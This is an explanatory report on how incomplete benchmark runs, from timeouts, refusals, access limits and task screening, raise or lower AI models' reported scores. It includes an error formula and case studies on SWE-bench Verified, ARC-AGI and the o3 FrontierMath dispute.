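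Choosing tasks that models have failed before makes sense when a study is about those failures. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 could solve more of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, if it had many more tries. Epoch AI drew ten tasks at random from those that no model had solved in any run and ran GPT-5 100 more times on each, but it solved none of them. GPT-5 solved 29% of the whole benchmark in a single run, so the zero result applies only to the previously unsolved tasks, as intended.

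### When there is no programming interface

Evaluators normally access a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software submit thousands of tasks automatically. Some models are available only on a website, where a person has to enter each task and copy the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had no API when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, so the group ran it by hand, and did so once, compared with 32 runs of GPT-5.

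The lack of an API mainly limited the number of attempts with Deep Think. It solved 29% of the tasks, the same as GPT-5 in a single run. GPT-5 solved 46% at least once in 32 runs, and a reader who compared the two models on that figure would wrongly conclude that Deep Think was far behind. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent 16 times itself, and Epoch AI graded the answers. This arrangement gives outsiders more data, but they have to trust the developer's account of how it ran the model.

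The website and the API may also give different results for nominally the same model. On MaterialFigBENCH, GPT-4o scored about 33% on the ChatGPT website and 26% through the API, and o1 scored about 44% on the website and 35% through the API. Yoshitake and colleagues collected one answer per task on the website and averaged eight or ten through the API, so some of the difference may be due to chance. An evaluator who fills gaps in an API run with answers from the website could still be mixing two systems.

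Gaps can also become permanent. By the time Yoshitake and colleagues wrote up their results, o1, o3-mini and o3-mini-high were no longer available in ChatGPT, so anyone who had run only some of the tasks on those models could not finish under the same conditions.

### Timeouts, usage limits and missing answers

An evaluator with an API and enough money may still not get an answer to every task. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level mathematics questions by 49 mathematicians. The team put these to successive groups of models between May and September 2026. They meant to run every question on every model they tested, but access limits affected the results in several ways.

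In May, Stump and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro below their highest reasoning settings because these models timed out too often at the highest ones. They ran GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. Lowering the setting kept the questions the same for every model but made the comparison less equal. If a model still failed to answer after three further tries, the researchers recorded the question as wrong.

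In September, Stump and colleagues left out Grok 4.7 altogether because they could not cap its total token use. The model can keep running its own tools without limit, and one test run used more than 9 million input tokens. They ran Gemini 3.8 Flash without code execution because, with it, the model regularly exceeded Google's limit on tool calls. Gemini gave no answer to 41 of the 100 questions, even after a second try, and they counted all 41 as unsolved.

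Counting missing answers as failures keeps coverage at 100%. Leaving them out would produce a subset score based only on the tasks each model finished. The table shows how much this choice affects the scores of six models in the Leipzig runs.

| Model | Attempts per question | Attempts with an answer | Correct, all attempts | Correct, answered attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 69% | 52% | 75% |
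| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 42% | 20% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 65% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3 | 100% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think | 3 | 83% | 47% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 59% | 41% | 69% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 if missing answers count as failures and 26 points ahead if they are left out. Counting them as failures is closer to a user's experience of the same setup, because a user who gets no answer still has an unsolved problem. But when a provider's time or usage limit causes the missing answers, this method partly measures the service instead of the model. Leaving them out usually overstates a model's ability, because models are more likely to run out of time or tokens on hard questions.

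The evaluators' persistence also matters. Stump and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro through the ChatGPT website and, whenever it failed to answer, ran the question again until it did. A contractor ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, and nobody repeated its failed attempts. Stump and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the two results are not directly comparable.

With better tools, a model can answer many of the questions it would otherwise leave unanswered. When GPT-5.6 Sol had web search but couldn't run code, it often used its whole token allowance on searches. It solved 68 questions and left 16 unanswered. With code execution and a higher reasoning setting, it answered every question and solved 90. The first run's 81% score on answered questions would have been a poor predictor of the second run's score, because the changes also affected questions the model had already answered.

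Some evaluators relax the limits instead. Sun and colleagues allowed four open-weight models three to nine times the usual time on Terminal-Bench, depending on the service that hosted them. This avoids penalizing a model for slow servers, but it gives faster models less time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, they counted a provider's refusal to answer as a wrong answer. Both policies are defensible, but a different choice would change the same model's score.

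### Tasks and models that are out of reach

A model that accepts only text cannot attempt a task that depends on a picture. When Yoshitake and colleagues tested OpenAI's models through the API, only three accepted figures, so the others could not take MaterialFigBENCH that way. When a benchmark mixes text and images, evaluators often keep only the text tasks. Li and colleagues dropped the five of LabBench's eight categories that needed images or information from outside papers and tables, as well as the image tasks in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

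They applied this rule to every model before testing, so they could not have chosen it to favor one model after seeing the results. It can still change the score, because reading a diagram may be harder or easier than reading a paragraph. Li and colleagues mark LabBench with an asterisk and warn against comparing their scores with earlier ones. The comparison would be worse if an evaluator gave text-only models just the text tasks, gave other models the whole benchmark, and put both on one leaderboard.

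Other tasks are unavailable because the benchmark's owner keeps them private. FACTS Grounding has 860 public tasks and 859 private ones, so an outsider working alone can run only about half of the benchmark. Some owners are also reluctant to send private tasks to a commercial API, because this puts the text on the developer's computers.

Public tasks may become easier for models than private ones, even if both were equally hard when the owner wrote them. The Leipzig questions, but not their answers, have been public since June 2026, and Stump and colleagues expect later models to score higher for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability. Scores on a public subset can become too high in the same way, and the evaluator would need results on the private tasks to detect this.

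A developer may keep its strongest model for internal use or share it with only a few partners. Everyone else is then unable to run any tasks on it, and the only results available are those the developer chooses to publish, usually after seeing them. The developer is selecting whole benchmarks as well as individual tasks, and outsiders cannot correct for this without knowing which tests it ran but did not report.

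A developer may also give outside testers a short period of access before release. If testers start with the quickest tasks, the ones left when access ends will mostly be long, and long tasks tend to be harder. Testers can avoid most of this bias by running the tasks in random order and finishing each one before counting it. The completed tasks are then close to a random sample whenever access ends, provided the testers also record any attempts that the deadline cut off.

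## How can a partial run raise or lower the solve rate?

A subset score is too high if the model would have a lower solve rate on the tasks left out than on the tasks the evaluator ran, and too low if it would have a higher one. The error equals the difference between these two rates multiplied by the share of the benchmark's tasks that were left out.

### The error formula

For each of the *N* tasks in a benchmark, let *R* be 1 if the evaluator ran the task and 0 if not. Let *Y* be 1 if the model solves the task, or would solve it if someone ran it, and 0 if it fails. Write E for an average over all *N* tasks. Then E(*R*) is the coverage *f*, and E(*Y*) is the full score. The product *RY* is 1 only for tasks that the evaluator ran and the model solved, so the subset score is E(*RY*)/*f*. Subtracting the full score gives

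subset score − full score = [E(*RY*) − E(*R*)E(*Y*)]/*f* = Cov(*R*, *Y*)/*f*

The expression in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*. It is positive if the run includes a larger share of the tasks the model can solve than of the tasks it can't, and negative if it includes a smaller share.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so the error is also

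ρ × σ<sub>Y</sub> × √((1 − *f*)/*f*)

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng used this form to compare huge but unrepresentative datasets with small random surveys. Meng (2018) points out in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that the form is pure algebra, so it holds for any selection rule, random or not.

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between a task being run and being solved, and it measures how unrepresentative the run is. The second, σ<sub>Y</sub>, is the standard deviation of the outcomes, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the solve rate on the full benchmark. It is largest when the model solves half the tasks and zero when it solves all or none, since any subset then has the same solve rate as the full benchmark. The third factor depends only on coverage. It equals 3 at 10% coverage, 2 at 20%, 1 at 50% and 0 at 100%.

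In the 500-task example, the model solves 80% of the 300 easy tasks and 30% of the 200 hard ones, so its full score is 60%. Suppose the evaluator runs 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, perhaps because the hard ones take too long. On average the model solves 64 of the easy tasks and 6 of the hard ones, for a score of 70%.

| | Solved | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not run | 230 | 170 | 400 |
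| All tasks | 300 | 200 | 500 |

The subset score is 70%, 10 points too high. The covariance is 70/500 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.02, which divided by the coverage of 0.2 gives 0.10. In Meng's form, ρ is about 0.10, σ<sub>Y</sub> is 0.49 and the coverage factor is 2, and their product is again 0.10.

At 20% coverage, even a correlation of 0.10 is enough to turn a 60% solve rate into 70%. With that correlation, a solvable task had a 23% chance of being in the run (70 of 300) and an unsolvable one had a 15% chance (30 of 200). The highest correlation possible here is 0.41, which would require a run containing only tasks the model can solve.

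The evaluator cannot calculate ρ from a partial run, because the run gives results only for the tasks that were run (*R* = 1) and none for the skipped tasks. The correlation also differs between models, even when the same rule selects the tasks. For a selection of the 35 MaterialFigBENCH tasks that other models had mostly failed, the complete results imply correlations from −0.16 for GPT-4o to −0.32 for GPT-5 thinking.

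### Running more tasks under the same rule

Suppose the evaluator can afford a longer run but still chooses four easy tasks for every hard one. The table shows the expected score, the random error and the 95% interval the evaluator would report by treating a score of 70% as if it came from randomly chosen tasks.

| Tasks run | Expected score | Random error (standard error) | Reported 95% interval |
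|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 5.5 points | 58% to 82% |
| 100 | 70% | 3.6 points | 62% to 78% |
| 200 | 70% | 2.2 points | 65% to 75% |
| 375 | 70% | 0.8 points | 68% to 72% |

As the run grows, the score stabilizes above the full score of 60%, and only the interval from the smallest run contains 60%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." At 375 tasks, the evaluator has run out of easy tasks and has to change the rule. The score then falls toward 60% as the remaining hard tasks come in.

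Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large online survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been no more accurate for estimating his support than a random sample of about 400 people.

The loss is much smaller for benchmarks because they have far fewer tasks than a country has voters. Meng shows that the error, measured in standard errors of a random draw of the same size, is ρ × √(*N* − 1). With a correlation (ρ) of 0.10, this is 2.3 standard errors for a benchmark of 500 tasks and about 12 for one of 14,000. In the example, the biased run of 100 tasks is about as inaccurate as a random draw of 23. A random draw of 50 tasks would be more accurate than a run of 375 in the four-to-one ratio.

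Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show the same effect on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated language models' responses. They picked rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, then analyzed the ratings as if they had picked at random. At 5% coverage, the correlation between a response's rating and its being picked had a magnitude of only 0.029, but by Meng's formula that is enough to shift the average by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The bias persisted as they picked more responses, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

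### Four rules and their effects

A partial run can score higher or lower than the full run, depending on the rule used to select its tasks. The table shows the effect of four such rules on the 500-task example, where the score on the full set is 60%.

| What the evaluator does | Solved, of tasks counted | Reported score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops 100 tasks that timed out | 300 of 400 | 75% | +15 points |
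| Keeps only tasks that a cheaper model failed | 126 of 270 | 47% | −13 points |
| Reruns every failure once and keeps the better result | 390 of 500 | 78% | +18 points |
| Draws five random sets of 100 and reports the best | 65 of 100 | 65% | +5 points |

The first row assumes that a timeout counts as a failure under the full rules. Dropping only failures reduces the total but not the number of solved tasks, so the score rises to the full score divided by the coverage, 60%/0.8 = 75%. No other rule with 80% coverage could raise the score more.

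Refusals can have the same effect. In *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a test that gives each task an estimated complexity in bits, Anthropic's models refused at least once on 22 of 51 tasks. The median complexity of those tasks was 176 bits, compared with 45 for the rest. The paper counted refusals, timeouts and cut-off replies as failures and reported the score on answered tasks separately. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, found that one grader declined a quarter of the tasks in one category while another declined none of them. If each grader were scored only on the tasks it answered, their scores would cover different tasks.

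In the second row, the cheaper model solves 70% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. It fails 90 easy tasks and 180 hard ones, of which the stronger model solves 72 and 54, or 47% overall. This assumes that the two models fail independently among tasks of the same type. Models tend to fail on the same tasks, so the stronger model's score would probably be below 47%.

Faulty tasks make this problem worse. If a task's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly fails it, so the task survives the screening. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate tasks have wrong official answers and a model solves 80% of the other 980. The model fails 216 tasks, and 9% of those are faulty, up from 2%. Phang, Chen and colleagues found signs of this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), when they filtered two language-understanding datasets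 to remove tasks that were easy for models. Human annotators agreed less about the remaining tasks, and the disagreement grew as the filtering model got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those tasks were hard, ambiguous or mislabeled.

In the third row, coverage is 100%, and the error comes from rerunning failed tasks and counting a success on either attempt as a solve. If the model has an 80% chance on every attempt at an easy task and a 30% chance at a hard one, a second try raises these to 96% and 51%. The 78% is then a correct estimate of pass@2 but much too high as a single-attempt solve rate. The gain is larger when the model's results vary more between attempts, and a model that always solved the same 300 tasks and failed the others would gain nothing.

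In the last row, every draw is random, and the bias comes only from choosing the best one. The best of five draws is on average 1.16 standard errors above the full score, or about 5 points here. Evaluators do much the same thing unintentionally when they try several subsets, or several ways of excluding "unsuitable" tasks, and stop when the result looks right.

Some evaluators have a good reason to choose tasks after seeing results. *FUSE* (2026) compares methods for picking the best of 50 answers to each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. No method can succeed on a question where all 50 answers are wrong, so the researchers removed such questions and used a subset of 649. Picking at random scored 52.1%, and their own method scored 54.3%. Every method would score zero on the removed questions, so both scores would be lower on a set that included them.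 If the removed questions made up a fifth of that set, the scores would be 41.7% and 43.4%, and the gain would shrink from 2.2 points to 1.8.

### Tasks that a particular model failed

Benchmark makers often test candidate tasks on existing models and discard the tasks those models solve. This keeps a benchmark from being too easy at launch, but it puts the models used for screening at a disadvantage.

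A failure is partly due to the difficulty of the task and partly due to bad luck on that attempt. Luck does not carry over to the next attempt, so a model that retries its failed tasks will usually solve some of them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Any lasting strengths and weaknesses of the model, such as a gap in its knowledge of chemistry, do carry over.

Suppose models A and B each solve half of 400 candidate tasks. Both always solve the same 100 tasks and always fail another 100. The benchmark's makers run A once on every task and keep the 200 that it fails. The result depends on how the models differ on the 200 tasks outside those two groups of 100.

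| The other 200 candidates | A, screening attempt | A, new attempt | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model has an even chance on every task | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Only A can solve 100 and only B can solve 100 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In both cases, A scores zero if the makers reuse the screening attempts as its result. A new attempt fully corrects this when the failures were due to luck, although both models still score well below 50% because the kept tasks are hard. When the failures come from lasting weaknesses, a new attempt does not help, and B looks far better than A even though the two are equally good on the full set of candidate tasks.

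In the best-known case, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), each question first went to several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models got it wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and expert reviewers cut these to 2,500.

Phan and colleagues ran the four screening models on the finished benchmark, and the scores ranged from 2.7% (GPT-4o) to 8.0% (o1). They attribute these scores to inconsistent guessing and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in the screening, scored 13.4%, but only on the questions without images, about 86% of the total. It may have scored higher than o1 because it is more capable, because those questions are easier, or because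 the questions were not screened against it. Grok 2 was not used in the screening either, but it scored only 3.0%.

When benchmark makers let authors revise a task until a model fails it, a task can be accepted because of a chance failure. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each version of a problem, an author who tries ten versions has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) describes 607 mathematics problems that authors wrote to defeat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking, revising or discarding those that did not. The older GPT-5 then solved 58% of them on average over five attempts. This shows that problems chosen to defeat one strong model can be fairly easy for another. It does not show that GPT-5 is better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, because the problems were selected using GPT-5.2 Thinking's failures and not GPT-5's.

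### Panels of models

Some benchmark makers screen tasks with a panel of models but don't require every model to fail. Stump and colleagues accepted a question for the Leipzig benchmark only if at most three of five models solved it. Under such a rule, a model's result affects whether a question is accepted only when exactly three of the other four models solve it. In that case, the question is kept and counts against the model if it fails, but is dropped if it succeeds, so the model gets no credit.

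In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the kept tasks if the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Li measured how much voting lowers a model's score, using random panels of models drawn from stored results. On a panel of eight, voting lowered a model's score by 4.1 points on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 6.5 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Each vote matters less on a larger panel, and the reduction fell to 0.4 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and 1.0 point with 64 on MMLU.

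Li also scored the BigCodeBench panel members on a second version of the prompts, with answers that were not used in the vote. The penalty with eight models fell from 4.05 points to 1.24. So about two-thirds of it came from luck or the wording of the prompt, and about a third from weaknesses that persisted across both versions.

Models related to those on the panel can share the disadvantage. When four of the panel's eight models came from one line, such as Qwen, other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel, relative to similar models from other lines. Phang and colleagues found a stronger effect when they tested 18 older models and filtered tasks with one model at a time. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when the tasks had been filtered with the base model they were built on, and none rose.

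The evidence from a real panel is less clear. MMLU-Pro removed MMLU questions that more than half of a panel of eight models had answered correctly. Li found stored results for five of the eight, from runs other than those used to remove questions. As a group, these five scored 1.7 points lower on the remaining questions than models of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b scored 5.4 points lower, but Yi-6B scored 1.1 points higher. A later review also removed questions, so Li could not attribute the whole difference to the panel.

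### How two models can swap places

If two evaluators run different subsets, the better model can score lower even though both scores are accurate for the tasks they cover. Suppose model A is the one from the 500-task example and model B is better at both kinds of task.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Full score | Tasks run | Subset score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30% | 60% | 80 easy, 20 hard | 70% |
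| Model B | 90% | 45% | 72% | 40 easy, 60 hard | 63% |

Model B leads Model A by 12 points on the full benchmark but trails it by 7 in the reported scores, because the selection rule raised A's score by 10 points and lowered B's by 9. Running more tasks in the same proportions would make both scores more precise, but the order would still be wrong.

Running both models on the same tasks prevents this kind of reversal, but the order can still change if the models have different strengths. Li gives a break-even point of *d*/*W*, where *W* is the share of tasks missing and *d* is one model's lead, in points, on the rest. The order reverses when that model's lead on the missing tasks is smaller than *d* by more than *d*/*W*. With a 4-point lead and 80% of the tasks missing, the break-even point is 5 points, so the other model needs to be more than 1 point ahead on the missing tasks. With 20%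 missing, it would need to be more than 16 points ahead.

Clear changes in ranking seem uncommon when all models run the same subset. Li compared 276 pairs of systems on SWE-bench Lite and on the larger set it comes from. Four pairs changed order, about as many as a random subset would produce. For SWE-bench Verified, two pairs did. None of these changes was statistically clear. Models with nearly equal scores are more likely to swap places. Zheng and Yang (*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, 2026) chose tasks on which different model families behaved most alike. In four of five benchmarks, close pairs swapped places more often on these tasks than on comparable random subsets.

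### When a partial run does no harm

A selection rule doesn't bias the solve rate if whether a task is run is unrelated to whether the model would solve it. Choosing tasks at random ensures this on average. Accidental losses can be just as harmless. For example, if a server fails for an hour while the tasks are running in random order, the lost tasks are a random selection.

Statisticians sort missing results into three types. Results are missing completely at random if the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the tasks or the outcomes. They are missing at random if the reason depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as each task's category. For example, an evaluator who runs more tasks from one category, but picks them randomly within it, can correct the score by weighting. Results are missing not at random if the reason depends on the outcome even after allowing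 for everything recorded, so the evaluator has to make assumptions about the missing tasks.

The type of missingness depends on the specific cause. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists slow connections, exceeded rate limits and safety refusals as reasons for results to be missing completely at random. That is plausible for a limit on requests per minute, which affects easy and hard tasks alike. It is much less plausible for a limit on tokens, which long attempts are more likely to reach, or for refusals, given the pattern in *Artificiality's First Exam*.

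A biased subset can also be good enough for a narrower purpose. If the rule for choosing tasks raises two models' scores by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. An evaluator who wants to know only how a model does on the chosen tasks has no missing results. And when few tasks are left out, the error is small whatever the rule, because it cannot exceed the share of tasks left out. A run that leaves out 10 of 500 tasks is within 2 points of the full score.

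## How much have partial runs changed published scores?

Where a complete run exists for comparison, missing tasks have changed scores by 0.1 to about 30 points. The change was smallest when evaluators dropped a few tasks that their computers could not run, and largest when a model answered the easier tasks and timed out on the harder ones. In some well-known disputes, the evaluators also used different scaffolds, model versions or amounts of computation, and these differences can affect scores more than the choice of tasks.

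### Tasks that would not run on SWE-bench Verified

To grade an answer on SWE-bench Verified, an evaluator has to rebuild an old version of a software project and run its tests. This process can fail even when the answer is correct. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists typical causes, such as tests that need network access and projects that are incompatible with the supporting software the task specifies. Epoch AI therefore scores models on 484 of the 500 tasks. Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, then corrected the faults and used all 500 for later models. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on a fixed set of 477.

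OpenAI left out the same 23 tasks when testing at least two models. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1, or 52.1% if the 23 tasks are counted as failures. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 74.9% for GPT-5, which would fall to 71.5% on the same assumption. Assuming that a model would fail all 23 tasks is very pessimistic. GPT-5's score would be at least one point too high only if the model solved 12 or fewer of them, or about half, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

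The 23 missing tasks are not a random sample. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that Django, a web framework, supplies nearly half of the benchmark. Only 2 of the missing tasks come from Django, while 7 come from Matplotlib, a plotting library. This imbalance does not necessarily bias the score. OpenAI published the names of the missing tasks, so anyone with complete results for another model can rescore it on the same 477 tasks.

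Epoch AI checked the effect of excluding 16 tasks against a public leaderboard that uses all 500. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% there and, by Epoch AI's calculation, would have scored 59.8% without the 16. These figures imply that it solved about 10 of the 16, or 63%, close to its rate on the others. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by 3.2 points at most, but the real effect is probably far smaller, because models on that leaderboard had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

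The check covers only one model, and the 16 tasks Epoch AI dropped are not the same set as the 23 OpenAI dropped. But both evaluators dropped tasks because of faults in their own setups rather than the model's behavior, so there is little reason to expect a large bias in either case.

The choice of scaffold has a much larger effect. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 solved 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. If GPT-5's score on 477 tasks is compared with a rival's score on 500, a difference in scaffolds could distort the comparison more than the 23 missing tasks.

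### Auditing only the failures

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem the engineers reported.

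The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 7 had various other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks. The rate for the whole benchmark may differ, because selecting tasks that a model fails also selects for faulty ones. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but the audit did not cover 362 tasks. It was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because a task looks solved when its test accepts a wrong answer, and an audit of failures leaves it out.

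Brand and Denain allowed for this selection in an earlier audit. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, checked 40 of them by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They applied this rate only to the unsolved tasks, which gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. OpenAI later found more flawed tasks than the 10% estimate implies, so either the estimate was too low or OpenAI's reviewers had a stricter standard.

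A better approach is to screen every task first. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* screened all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro with an automated filter, which flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Those are 70% and 87% of the flagged tasks, but only 27% and 34% of the benchmark. The engineers also found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

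Removing the 82 flawed tasks from SWE-bench Verified could raise a score of 80.9% by at most about 16 points. A model with that score has solved about 404 of the 500 tasks. If none of those were flawed, it would score about 97% on the remaining 418. The actual rise would be smaller, because models do pass some flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the model had seen relevant material in training.

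The possible effect has since shrunk. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 2026. If the run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Removing those 82 could raise its score by at most 3 points. The high score does not show whether the model worked out what the flawed tests required or remembered it.

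### ARC-AGI answers that never came back

ARC-AGI is a series of grid-puzzle benchmarks in which the model has to work out a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind it, tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 at low, medium and high reasoning settings. At the high setting, both models often timed out or returned nothing.

The table compares the partial results in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) with the scores ARC Prize later published in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

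| Model at high setting | Benchmark | Tasks answered | Solved, of those answered | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini | ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% | 58.7% |
| o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini | ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% | 6.1% |

The tasks that returned answers differed from the rest. ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more accurate than later ones, and that wrong answers tended to use more tokens. Models at lower settings were also less likely to solve the tasks that never returned an answer. ARC Prize therefore kept the high-setting runs off its leaderboard. It published the partial figures in its article for transparency, warning that they were unrepresentative and at best an upper limit on performance.

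The later scores support that decision. On ARC-AGI-1, the partial results were too high by 21 points for o3 and 30 points for o4-mini. If the later scores are right, o3 could solve 48% of the tasks that had not returned a result, and o4-mini could solve 46%. The partial results also put o4-mini 7 points ahead of o3, but its later score was 2 points lower than o3's.

Counting the missing answers as failures would have been even less accurate, giving o3 about 30% and o4-mini about 26%, or 31 and 33 points too low. When most answers are missing, neither dropping them nor counting them as failures gives a usable score.

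The later scores come from new attempts, so some of the difference may be due to chance or to changes in how the Foundation ran the models. The missing answers were partly due to connection problems. ARC Prize explains that its software used a "synchronous" option, which waits for the whole answer to a single request, and that these requests repeatedly timed out when the model reasoned for a long time. OpenAI had begun to offer a background mode for such requests.

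The ARC-AGI-2 results are too few to show much about bias. o3's 6% comes from solving one task out of 15, and o4-mini's 18% from solving two out of 11. One more or one fewer solved task would have changed these scores by about 7 and 9 points, respectively.

The Foundation did accept a run with a small gap. At the medium setting, o3 answered 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the Foundation counted the other 7 as failures and published a score of 53%. Dropping them would have given 57%. The Foundation still counted missing answers as failures in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The leaderboard labels results "preview" if they may rest on incomplete testing, and it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The cost limit leaves out whole systems rather than individual tasks, so the best score shown may be lower than the best score anyone has obtained.

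### The dispute over o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) noted that earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. Two other pairs of results in the table help to explain the gap.

| Model | Tested by | When | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
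| o3, pre-release version | OpenAI | December 2024 | 10% or less, and over 25% |
| o3-mini, high setting | OpenAI | Early 2025 | 32% |
| o3-mini, high setting | Epoch AI | Early 2025 | 11% |
| o3, released version | Epoch AI | April 2025 | About 10% |
| o3, released version, high setting | OpenAI | August 2025 | 15.8% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, allowed more computation, or tested on a different set of problems. The two organizations may also have tested different versions of o3.

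OpenAI's result may come from an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed all 110 added problems, its score would be 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI had also set aside 10 problems as public examples. Even if all 10 were among the 45 solved, 35 out of 290 would remain, or 12%, which is still above 10%.

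The true effect is probably much smaller, since o3 would be unlikely to fail all 110 added problems. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of all the problems and 28% of the hardest tier, so adding harder problems should not have changed its score much. The same arithmetic for o3-mini gives 17% to 20% on the larger set, well above the 11% that Epoch AI measured.

**More computation.** BusinessGhana reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the time that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the o3 announcement had included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. If OpenAI got both scores on the same problems, the settings alone account for a gap as large as the one in dispute. Glazer had also read the reasoning from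 o3-mini's high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model used the extra length to find and correct its own mistakes. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance.

OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation that the released o3 was not the model it had demonstrated in December. ARC-AGI-1 results give some idea of how much this could affect scores, because the Foundation tested both versions on the same kind of private task set. The early version scored 76% at its lower computation setting, at about $200 per task. The released version scored 61% at its high setting, at about $0.50 per task. But ARC Prize notes that the early version had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so the 15-point gap does not isolate the effect of the change in model and computation.

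OpenAI's 15.8% and Epoch AI's 10% are both scores for the released version of o3, so a change of version cannot explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because the standard error of Epoch AI's score is only about 1.8 points. The scaffold, the reasoning settings and the choice of problems could each have contributed, but we can't tell from the two scores how much each one did.

Computation and the change of model probably explain most of the gap between 25% and 10%, and the choice of problems explains a small part. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, noted that both the model and the problem set had changed and advised readers to look closely at version numbers. Readers would also have needed to know the computation settings, which OpenAI did not describe in any detail.

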